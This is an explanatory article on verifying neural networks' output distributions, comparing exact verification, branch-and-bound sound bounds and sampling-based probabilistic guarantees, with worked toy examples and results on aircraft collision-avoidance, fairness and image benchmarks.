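# Verifying a Neural Network's Output Distribution: What Can Be Certain and What Can Only Be Probable

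## What does it mean to verify an output distribution?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. Training sets its weights, the constants in those multiplications. After training, as long as nobody changes the weights, the network is a fixed function, so the same input gives the same output. Verifying its output distribution means establishing how probable its various outputs are when either the input or the answer is chosen at random. This requires a proof, or at least a procedure with a proved limit on how often it goes wrong. The field grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and most of its results so far concern small networks that steer machines or sort people's records.

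### Where the probabilities come from

Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, describe the usual setting. An input $x$ arrives at random from some distribution $D$, the input distribution, and the network $f$ maps it to $f(x)$ without any randomness of its own. The output is random all the same, because the input was. For any set $S$ of outputs,

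$$P(f(x) \in S) = D(\{x : f(x) \in S\}),$$

which means: add up the probability of all the inputs that lead into $S$. These probabilities make up the output distribution.

A single rectified linear unit, the most common non-linear step in such networks, shows the effect. It returns $\max(0, x)$. If the input is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the output is exactly 0 half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. If the input is instead drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, the probability that the output is exactly 0 drops from one half to zero, although the network is unchanged.

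An output distribution therefore depends on both the network and the input distribution, and a proof about one pairing does not carry over to another. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) encountered this in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* with a small network that predicts whether a person has a high salary from their age, years of education and capital gains. Their fairness condition required the rate of favourable predictions for women to be at least 85% of the rate for men. Under an input distribution from an older benchmark, which gave some probability to negative ages, their program proved that the network met the condition. When they restricted the distribution to realistic values, the program proved that the network violated it. The two proofs do not conflict, because they use different input distributions.

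A language model has an output distribution even when the input never varies. From one fixed prompt the network computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Separate software then picks a token at random in those proportions, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

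$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, that answer comes up 40% of the time. The network is still a fixed function, and the randomness comes from a separate step that samples each token. An operator can remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, which gives a single response probability 1. When the prompts also vary, as they do for a public chatbot, the output distribution is the average of the response probabilities over all prompts, weighted by how likely each prompt is.

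### Every input, one property, or the whole distribution

A property is a yes-or-no condition on an output that a fixed procedure can check, such as "contains no private address" or "is not negative". The classic question in neural-network verification is whether the network's output has a given property for every input in some region. This question doesn't involve probability, and one counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no.

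*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) objects that a verifier's "no" leaves out how often a network fails. Its toy network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never return a negative number. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so an ordinary verifier answers "no" and stops. It would give the same answer for a network that failed on a single point. The paper also tests the toy network on a 101 × 101 grid with steps of 0.01, where it fails on 8,951 of the 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

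The violation rate is the share of inputs that fail. Measuring it replaces the claim about all inputs with a claim about the probability of one property. Marzari and colleagues treat the rate as the probability of an unsafe output, which is correct if every input in the region is equally likely. If the inputs are concentrated in one part of the region, the true probability of failure could be much higher or lower.

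Mangal and colleagues think probabilistic claims are the right ones for neural networks in general. They argue that because training is itself a random process, a network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and one that fails only on very improbable inputs may still deserve to count as robust. This argument is persuasive when inputs arise naturally, but much less so when an adversary chooses them, because an adversary can search for inputs that cause failures, however rarely they occur by chance.

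A claim about the whole distribution is more demanding again, because it covers every property of the output at once. With few possible outputs it can be within reach. Boetius, Leue and Sutter worked on a network that chooses among five pieces of advice for an aircraft. They took a reference input, let two of its five numbers vary by up to 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each piece of advice. For one reference input, to which the network's own answer was "weak right", the results were these:

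| Advice | Proved limits on its probability |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 62.2% to 62.3% |
| Strong right | 18.5% to 18.6% |
| Strong left | 15.8% to 15.9% |
| Weak right | 3.4% to 3.5% |
| Weak left | 0.0%, to one decimal place |

Five narrow intervals determine the distribution of the advice almost completely, and they show how rarely "weak right" remains the advice after a small disturbance. A language model has too many possible responses to list this way, because the number of possible texts multiplies with every token.

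The probability of any single property can be calculated from the whole distribution. A proof that a claim holds for all inputs in a region also implies that the probability of failure is zero for any input distribution that stays inside the region. However, the probability of a single property does not determine the whole distribution, and a failure probability of zero does not prove the claim for every input, because a network with continuous inputs can still fail at isolated points.

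### The probability in the claim and the confidence in the procedure

"This network fails on at most 2% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence" contains two probabilities that are easily confused. The 2% is a limit on the network's failure rate under its input distribution, while the 99.9% describes the reliability of the procedure used to calculate that limit. The procedure tests the network on randomly chosen inputs and calculates a limit from the results. For any network, the probability that it gives a false limit is provably at most one in a thousand.

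The 99.9% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct limit over repeated use. It doesn't mean that the network works on 99.9% of inputs, since it may fail on 2% of them. Nor is it the probability that this network's failure rate is below 2%, because that rate is a fixed but unknown number, and the limit is either correct or incorrect. Getting more confidence from the same sample requires a looser limit, perhaps 2.5%, but the network's failure rate stays the same. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues use separate symbols, $R$ for the fraction of the input region that is safe and $\alpha$ for the confidence that $R$ is a correct lower limit.

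A claim about a probability needs no confidence level if it was reached without relying on chance. For example, the network fails on 8,951 of the toy grid's 10,201 points, so a point picked at random from the grid makes it fail with probability 8,951/10,201. That probability is certain because it comes from counting.

### One aircraft network, three results

Exact verification derives a probability, or bounds on it, by a calculation that covers every possible case. The bounds can be far apart and still count as exact if they are sound, meaning certain to be correct as long as the stated assumptions hold. An exact method is complete if it settles every question of its kind in finite time.

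A probabilistic guarantee is a statement produced by a random procedure, together with a proof that the procedure errs with at most a stated probability. The confidence level, such as 99.9%, is the proven minimum probability that the procedure produces a correct statement. Most such procedures use independent sampling, which draws each test case from the same distribution regardless of the others. Boetius and colleagues call these methods "probably sound". An empirical estimate is a number from tests, extrapolation or a model. It may be excellent, but nobody has proved a limit on its error.

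Boetius, Leue and Sutter compare results of the first two kinds on a standard test case, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs that describe an encounter with another aircraft and six hidden layers of 50 units. The five outputs are scores for the five pieces of advice listed above, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The property being checked is that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advice. Marzari and colleagues report in their paper on counting that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property for at least one input. Boetius, Leue and Sutter compare results on how often one of these networks, N4,3, violates it when all inputs in the region are equally likely.

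| Result for N4,3 | Kind of support | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43% | Exact verification, single value | 8 h 46 min |
| 1.12% to 1.75% | Exact verification, sound bounds | 1 h |
| At most 3.61% | Probabilistic guarantee, 99.9% confidence | 65 s |

*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) reports the single value. Its program divides the input region until every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. The result shows that N4,3 breaks the rule with probability 1.43% if inputs are uniform over the region. We can also use it to check whether the rate is below any given threshold. For example, the rate is below 1.5% but not below 1.4%.

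Boetius and colleagues also divide the region, but they report limits on the rate while some pieces are still undecided. The limits were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, 0.61% and 2.26% after a minute, and 0.96% and 1.92% after ten minutes. Each pair was already correct when the program reported it, and is just as certain as the single value but less precise. The last pair proves that the rate is below 2% but leaves open whether it is below 1.5%. Because its lower limit is above zero, it also proves that the claim about all inputs is false. Such a range is enough for many purposes, and it may be all one can get. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies inputs with bell-curve noise, regards the exact calculation as intractable and aims for a guaranteed range from the start.

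The sampling method gave an upper limit of 3.61% on the failure rate, and its limits are wrong in at most one run in a thousand. This result does not show whether the rate is below 2%. It also gives no lower limit, so on this evidence alone the network might never fail. We know the limit is correct only because someone else calculated the exact rate, which is 1.43%. A longer table in the same paper gives a limit of 2.43% after 41 seconds for the same network and method. A random procedure can return different limits on different runs, and both of these are correct because they are above 1.43%.

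None of the three results measures how badly the network fails. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) raises this point against the statistical technique behind the 3.61%, which limits the fraction of future cases that fall outside the estimated range of outputs but not how far outside they fall. Even an exact violation rate has this gap, since it counts small and large violations equally.

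The hour and the 65 seconds can be compared with each other, but not with the 8 hours 46 minutes, which was measured on a different machine. Boetius and colleagues ran both their own program and the sampling method on a machine with a 2013 processor and no graphics card. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli used a desktop computer with a 2022 processor and a modern graphics card, and they attribute most of the long running time to writing partial results to disk. The three results also make certainty look quicker to reach than it usually is. After ten seconds, the sound upper limit was 2.92%, lower than the 3.61% from sampling. But over the 36 networks in the longer table, the sound method was both tighter and faster on only 13, and on 20 the sampling method had the lower upper limit even after the sound method had run for a minute.

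Even the certain figures depend on assumptions. Boetius and colleagues ignore the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, though they think their method could be extended to cover them. The assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed matters more in practice. Real encounters are not spread evenly over the region, so 1.43% is not an estimate of how often the network would break the rule in flight.

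An ordinary test can do better on that last point. Suppose an engineer runs N4,3 on 10,000 recorded encounters of the relevant kind and it breaks the rule in 150 of them, or 1.5%. Unlike the uniform distribution, the recordings contain information about the situations that aircraft actually get into. The percentage is an empirical estimate, and it doesn't show how far off it might be. But if the engineer can also show that the encounters are independent samples from a stated distribution, a calculation from the sample size turns the estimate into a probabilistic guarantee. Even without statistics, a single genuine failure in the test disproves the claim about all inputs.

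Random testing can miss rare failures even when the sample is large. In the paper with the exact count for N4,3, Marzari and colleagues also tested a smaller network with three inputs on one million random samples and found no violations of the property, which gave an estimated violation rate of 0%. Their exact method gave a rate of 0.00012%, or slightly more than one input in a million. At that rate, a million independent samples will contain no violations about 30% of the time. Ten thousand samples, a respectable size for a test set, will contain none about 99% of the time. An output so improbable that ordinary sampling is unlikely to show it is called a tail event. When a network's failures are tail events, a test can accurately report that it found none.

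## When can an output probability be proved exactly or bounded with certainty?

Proving an output probability requires the network's weights, a complete description of the input distribution, a property that a fixed procedure can check, and enough computing time to cover every case.

Knowing the weights matters most when the inputs are continuous, because no matter how many inputs an engineer tests, the network could behave unexpectedly between two of them, and only analyzing the weights can rule this out. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it is enough to run the network on all of them, without examining the weights.

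A program must be able to calculate the probability that the input distribution assigns to a given region of inputs. Boetius and colleagues require a formula for the probability of any box, a region defined by a lower and an upper limit on each input. Most standard distributions of a single variable have such a formula, and so do mixtures of them. Bayesian networks, which build the joint distribution of several variables from tables of conditional probabilities, also have one. Correlated normal variables do not, but they can be written as linear combinations of independent normal variables, which an extra first layer of the network can compute. A distribution that meets the requirement may still differ from the inputs the network receives in use.

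The property is usually written as a number that is zero or more when the property holds. For example, "the network scores answer A at least as high as answer B" becomes "the score of A minus the score of B is at least 0".

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input and two rectified linear units (ReLUs):

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x-3), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

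The input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the question is how probable it is that $f(x)$ is at least 0.3.

Both units return 0 until $x$ reaches 0.5, so the output is 0 up to that point. Between 0.5 and 0.75 only the first unit is active, and the output rises as $2x-1$ to a peak of 0.5. Beyond 0.75 both are active, and the output falls as $2-2x$, back to 0 at $x=1$. The output equals 0.3 at $x=0.65$ and $x=0.85$. The property holds between those two points and nowhere else, so the probability is exactly 0.2.

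We can also bound the probability without solving for the crossing points. We cut the interval into equal pieces and find the lowest and highest values of $f$ on each. A piece satisfies the property throughout if its lowest value is at least 0.3, violates it throughout if its highest value is below 0.3, and is otherwise undecided. The total length of the satisfying pieces is a lower limit on the probability, and adding the length of the undecided pieces gives an upper limit.

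When the interval is split into eighths, $f$ runs between 0.25 and 0.5 on the two pieces from 0.625 to 0.875, so both are undecided. On the other six pieces, $f$ never exceeds 0.25. The probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.25. When the interval is split into sixteenths, $f$ stays between 0.375 and 0.5 on the two pieces next to the peak, so they count as satisfying and the lower limit rises to 0.125.

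| Number of pieces | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.1875 | 0.2188 |
| 128 | 0.1875 | 0.2031 |
| 256 | 0.1953 | 0.2031 |

The bounds in every row are certain. Once the interval is divided into eighths or smaller pieces, only the two pieces containing 0.65 and 0.85 are undecided. A program that starts with the whole interval and halves only undecided pieces therefore reaches the last row after examining 29 pieces.

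These figures use the true range of $f$ on each piece, which is hard to find for a realistic network. Verifiers instead calculate a range that is certain to contain the true one. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network step by step. On the piece from 0.75 to 0.8125, the first unit returns between 0.5 and 0.625 and the second between 0 and 0.25, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between 0.25 and 0.625. The true range is narrower, from 0.375 to 0.5, because interval arithmetic combines the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, although no single input produces both. With sixteen pieces, it would give limits of 0.0625 and 0.3125, which are wider but still correct.

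CROWN, a bounding method that several of the programs below use, loses less information. It passes linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain numbers, so it accounts for both units rising together. On the same piece, it recovers $2-2x$ exactly.

### Exact distributions from linear pieces

The toy network is linear on each of three stretches because each unit is either active or inactive throughout a stretch. A ReLU network with more inputs likewise divides the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and on each polytope its output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant.

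Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, use this to calculate the cumulative distribution function $F(y) = P(f(x) \le y)$, which determines the whole output distribution. Their method requires the input density to be a piecewise polynomial on a bounded box. For a given $y$, the program cuts each polytope with a flat surface and keeps the part where $f(x) \le y$. It divides that part into pieces on which the density is a single polynomial, then divides those pieces into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. A known formula gives the integral of a polynomial over a simplex, and the sum of these integrals is $F(y)$.

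For the toy network, $F(y) = 0.5 + y$ when $0 \le y < 0.5$. So $F(0.3) = 0.8$, and the probability of an output of at least 0.3 is 0.2. For a different input density, we integrate that density over the same pieces. If the density is $2x$, which makes large inputs more likely, the probability of an output of at least 0.3 is the integral of $2x$ from 0.65 to 0.85, which is 0.3.

Many networks use smooth steps such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, and have no linear pieces. Kofnov and colleagues enclose these networks between two ReLU networks. Where the curve bends upwards, straight lines between points on it lie above it and tangents lie below, and where it bends downwards the roles swap. This gives a piecewise linear function on each side of the curve, and a few ReLUs can reproduce any such function. The program builds an upper and a lower network layer by layer, swapping the two wherever a weight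 is negative. If $L(x) \le f(x) \le U(x)$ for every input, then

$$P(U(x) \le y) \;\le\; P(f(x) \le y) \;\le\; P(L(x) \le y),$$

and the exact method can calculate both outer probabilities. Input densities that are not piecewise polynomial get the same treatment, with a simpler function above and another below. More segments bring the limits closer to the truth. Kofnov and colleagues state the result for continuous, monotonic steps that are piecewise twice continuously differentiable, and they extend it to softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

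Their tests used small networks with one to three random inputs. One network had layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and predicted the progress of diabetes from patient data. They added normally distributed noise to one feature of each patient, and the upper and lower limits on $F$ for this network were 0.013 apart on average. Across all the datasets, the average gap ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.076.

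Kofnov and colleagues also estimated the same distributions from 100 million random samples. In the diabetes test, an average of 7 out of 20 estimates per patient fell outside the proved limits. With 100 million samples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 0.00005, so estimates can fall outside the limits only where the limits are extremely close together, and then only by tiny amounts. Sampling alone still gives no certain limit on an estimate's error.

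### Branch and bound

Listing every polytope is wasteful if the question concerns only one property. Large parts of the input space may satisfy it, or violate it, by a wide margin, and there the individual pieces don't matter. Branch and bound takes advantage of this by dividing the input space only where it has to. The program of Boetius and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a single box that contains every possible input, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.
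2. Pick the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
3. Use CROWN or a similar method to bound the network's output on each of them.
4. If the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If it fails throughout, subtract the box's probability from the upper limit. Set the box aside in either case.
5. Cut each remaining box in two along one input, report the current limits, and return to step 2.

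When an input has no upper limit, such as an idealised income that starts at zero, the program splits its range at 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time until the remaining part has negligible probability. When a claim involves several probabilities, such as a fairness condition on the ratio of two rates, the program bounds each probability separately and combines the bounds by interval arithmetic until the claim is settled.

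The proof that the limits are sound is short. Let $p$ be the true probability, and let $S_t$ and $V_t$ be the regions that the program has set aside as satisfying and violating after $t$ rounds. If the output bounds in step 3 are correct, every input in $S_t$ really satisfies the property and every input in $V_t$ really violates it. A region cannot have more probability than a larger region that contains it, so

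$$P(S_t) \le p \quad\text{and}\quad P(V_t) \le 1-p, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad P(S_t) \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - P(V_t).$$

The limits are correct whichever boxes the program picks and wherever it cuts them. A poor choice only slows the search, so designers can use guesswork, and even random sampling, to guide it.

Li and colleagues' 2026 method draws random inputs from an undecided region to decide where to cut it, keeping mainly those whose outputs lie close to the border between safe and unsafe. It fits a regression tree to these inputs, a standard statistical tool that cuts a space into boxes of similar points. The boxes, called probabilistic hulls, follow the border better than those made by blind halving. CROWN then checks each box, and only boxes that pass affect the limits, so the final range is certain even though the cuts depend on random samples.

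On nine of the aircraft networks, with normally distributed inputs, the proved ranges for the probability of safe output were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. ProbStar, an older program that traces sets of inputs through a ReLU network, gave wider ranges and took longer on all nine. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of them. This last comparison favors the new method, because the plain version always halves the longest side of a box, whereas Boetius and colleagues, in their own experiments, choose the side by estimating which cut will help most.

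### When the probability equals the threshold

Sound limits that keep getting closer settle almost every question in finite time, but the method is incomplete because it can run forever when the threshold equals the true probability. In the toy network, that probability is 0.2. The lower limit proves that the probability is at least 0.19 once the pieces are 1/256 wide, and the upper limit proves that it is below 0.21 once they are 1/128 wide. But halving never settles whether it is at least 0.2. The cuts fall only on fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and neither 0.65 nor 0.85 is such a fraction, so the lower limit always stays below 0.2 and the upper limit always stays above it.

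Boetius and colleagues therefore prove completeness only for claims in which the quantity of interest differs from its threshold. They consider this restriction mild because one can always raise the threshold slightly. In the toy example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.2001 turns a true claim into a false one, which the program would correctly report as false. An engineer who chose 0.2 as a round number will hardly care about the difference, but the program still hasn't determined whether the original claim is true.

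Their theorem also excludes networks whose output is exactly on the boundary of the property for a whole region of inputs. The toy network is excluded if the property is "$f$ is at least 0", because half of all inputs give exactly 0. If the lower bounds on the output approached 0 without reaching it, those inputs would never be decided, and the upper and lower bounds on the probability would stay 0.5 apart.

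Completeness also requires the program to eventually process every box with positive probability and to keep cutting along every input, and the output bounds must tighten as the boxes shrink. The cutting rule that worked best in the experiments of Boetius and colleagues does not guarantee that every input keeps being cut. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side meets this condition and runs at about the same speed.

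The threshold problem disappears if the division can end. With finitely many possible inputs, the boxes eventually shrink to single points and the two limits meet. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) achieves the same for continuous inputs by splitting on the network's units, separating the inputs that make a given ReLU active from those that make it inactive. The splitting ends because a network has finitely many units, and once every unit's state is fixed, the output is linear and needs no further bounding. For the toy network, two such splits recover the three stretches and the exact answer of 0.2, which confirms that the probability is at least 0.2. However, the resulting regions are polytopes instead of boxes, so their probabilities are much harder to calculate.

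### Why the cost grows so quickly

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is easy to check given a solution. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and is at least as hard as every other problem in #P. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

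Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the inputs for which a network violates a property is #P-complete, assuming that inputs have a limited number of decimal places and so form a finite grid. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula of three-term clauses so that the formula is true. An earlier proof had shown how to translate any such formula into a network. Marzari and colleagues show that this translation pairs every assignment that makes the formula true with exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the formula's solutions.

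Computing bounds can also be hard. If a formula has 50 variables and all $2^{50}$ choices are equally likely, each has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, so upper and lower bounds closer together than that determine the number of solutions. Even loose bounds are hard to compute if the lower bound must be above zero whenever a violation exists, because it would then show whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

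This is a worst-case result. As Boetius and colleagues point out, it does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. That depends on the method and the network.

The exact method of Kofnov and colleagues is limited mainly by the number of polytopes it must handle. With $d$ inputs and $L$ layers of at most $n$ units, this number grows at most in proportion to $n^{dL}$. For two inputs and three layers of 12 units, $n^{dL}$ is about 3 million. For one of the aircraft networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, it is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. A trained network may have far fewer polytopes than this formula allows, but that is not guaranteed.

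The computation needed for branch and bound on the inputs depends mainly on the border between satisfying and violating inputs. In the toy network the border is two points, so two pieces remain undecided however finely the program divides the inputs. With two inputs the border is a curve, and halving the width of the boxes roughly doubles the number needed to cover it. With $d$ inputs the factor is about $2^{d-1}$, which is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine. Li and colleagues tested their method on a nine-input controller that lands a rocket. The proved ranges were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide, and a range 0.65 wide still leaves most probabilities possible.

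Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark called MiniACSIncome to find the limits of their own program. The task is to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using between one and eight facts such as sex, age, education and working hours. The program must again prove or disprove a fairness condition on the predictions for women and men. All the inputs take discrete values, so one could try every combination. There are 2 combinations with one input, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight.

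Trying everything was faster with up to three input variables, and branch and bound was faster with more. On a desktop computer without a graphics card, branch and bound settled the claim in under 30 minutes for up to seven variables, but with eight it had not finished after an hour. All of these networks had a single layer of ten units, so the extra time came from the added inputs.

With four input variables, the running time hardly changed when the network's single layer grew from ten units to 10,000, or when the network had ten layers of ten units. But the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, and they may have learned an equally simple decision boundary. A network that needs 10,000 units for its task could be much harder to verify.

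### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Branch and bound treats every network the same way, but someone who knows how a particular network works may be able to skip most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained weights into an algorithm people can follow.

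Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs ($64^4$). If all are equally likely, a network's accuracy is the probability that its output is correct, so a proof of accuracy is a proof about its output distribution. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

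The networks used a simple method. A transformer uses attention to weight each item in its input. In these networks, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, so the largest number received most of the attention. The network then copied whatever it attended to into its answer. The order of the numbers had little effect.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a calculation, applied to any weights of this architecture, never returns more than the true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one trained network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the record.

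| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, but bound sums crudely | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that a one-layer transformer without other components answers correctly on every mixture of certain simple sequences if it answers correctly on the sequences themselves. These sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, so it doesn't have to check each order. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and still guarantees an error rate below 5% on average, though the true rate is 0.08%.

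The two shortest proofs need about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other because it handles sums differently. When two terms depend on the same number, the weaker proof takes the worst value of each term separately, even if no single number produces both. Interval arithmetic lost precision in the toy network for the same reason. The better proof splits one term into its average and a small remainder, so impossible combinations loosen the bound less.

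Leftover errors are a harder problem. An explanation never accounts for all of the weights, and a sound proof must allow for the worst effect the unexplained part could have. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of three matrices in the attention calculation with a simpler version, which introduced a small error in each. In the real network these errors mostly don't accumulate, but the proof had to allow for the worst case, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. They suggest, as one option, estimating the typical effect of the errors instead of the worst one, but this would give an estimate rather than a sound bound.

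Later work has extended the approach to other toy tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as finding the single rotation that equals two rotations in succession. It turns its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs of accuracy, and the new explanation gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for a more general starting point in sparse crosscoders, tools that describe a network's internal activity using a list of features shared across its layers, but leaves constructing a formal compact proof to future work.

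### The largest networks so far

Image classifiers are the largest networks in this line of work. Wang and Tsiotras take an image that a network classifies correctly, add a little normally distributed noise to every pixel, and ask whether the network still classifies it correctly with a probability of at least 95%. They compared their program, which splits on units, with Boetius and colleagues' program, which splits on inputs. Each program had two minutes per question. The table shows the share of questions each program settled on some standard benchmarks. For the unit-splitting program, it uses the better of two versions.

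| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting on inputs | Splitting on units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| Colour photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

It is better to cut the input space when there are only a few inputs and to split on units when there are many. The results in the last column are not certain, however. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete when it calculates the probability of each region exactly. In the experiments, that calculation took too long for high-dimensional noise, so they estimated the probabilities from random samples. Their answers are therefore probabilistic guarantees, nearly all with a confidence level above 99.99%.

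The input-splitting program calculates its probabilities by formula, so its answers are certain, and it can answer some questions about large networks. It settled 43% of the questions about a network for colour photographs that has ten hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 12.6 million weights. The average running time was 68.02 seconds per question, and questions that reached the two-minute limit account for 68.00 seconds of that. The program must therefore have settled the others almost at once, probably from the first set of bounds with little or no splitting.

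At this size, a single linear bound could therefore give certainty when the noise was small enough or the network scored one class far enough above the others. Each result covers one image and inputs close to it. Gross and colleagues proved a result for every possible input, but their network had one layer and took four numbers as input.

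## What does a guarantee based on random samples say?

Sampling only requires drawing inputs, running the network and checking the outputs, so it works without the network's weights or a formula for the input distribution. If the network fails on $k$ of $n$ independent samples, $k/n$ is the natural estimate of its failure rate $p$. A proven bound on how far $k/n$ is likely to be from $p$ turns this estimate into a probabilistic guarantee.

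### Confidence is cheap and precision is not

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem from 1963, gives such a proof for every possible failure rate. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th sample is a failure and 0 if it isn't. For any positive number $t$, the probability that the estimate is too high by at least $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}-p \ge \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,E\!\left[e^{t\sum_i (X_i-p)}\right] = e^{-tn\varepsilon}\left(E\!\left[e^{t(X_1-p)}\right]\right)^n \le e^{-tn\varepsilon+nt^2/8}.$$

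The first step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. The equality uses independence, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The last step is a lemma of Hoeffding's about quantities confined to an interval of length 1. Choosing $t = 4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so

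$$P\!\left(\left|\tfrac{k}{n}-p\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this error probability at or below $\beta$, we need $n \ge \ln(2/\beta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples.

| Margin of error | Confidence | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 381 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| 0.005 | 99.9% | 152,019 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 3,800,452 |
| 0.01 | all but one in a trillion | 141,621 |

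Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed. Reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a trillion multiplies the number of samples by only 3.7, because the formula uses the logarithm of the error probability.

The difference matters when each sample is slow to collect. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and its 381 simulated runs took two hours. At that speed, reducing the chance of a wrong guarantee to one in a trillion, with the same margin of 0.1, would take 1,417 runs, or about seven and a half hours. Reducing the margin to 0.01 at 99.9% confidence would take more than eight days, and reducing it to 0.001 would take more than two years.

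The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of its inputs. For the nine-input rocket controller, branch and bound left some probabilities in a range 0.65 wide, but 38,005 samples would be enough to estimate each one to within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence. A larger network only increases the computation needed for each sample.

### Tests with few failures or none

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for failure rates near zero, which are usually the interesting ones. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the exact probabilities of the binomial distribution instead. For an upper limit, it finds the failure rate $u$ at which $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ trials would have probability exactly $\beta$:

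$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j} = \beta.$$

If the true rate is above $u$, a count as low as the one observed occurs in at most a fraction $\beta$ of tests. So $u$ is an upper limit on the true rate with confidence $1-\beta$.

With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^n = \beta$, so $u = 1-\beta^{1/n}$. This limit is approximately $3/n$ at 95% confidence and $7/n$ at 99.9%. For 3,000 trials with no failures, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.0998%. A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 2.2% from the same data.

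| Failure rate below | Clean trials for 95% | For 99.9% | For all but one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 27,618 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 276,297 |

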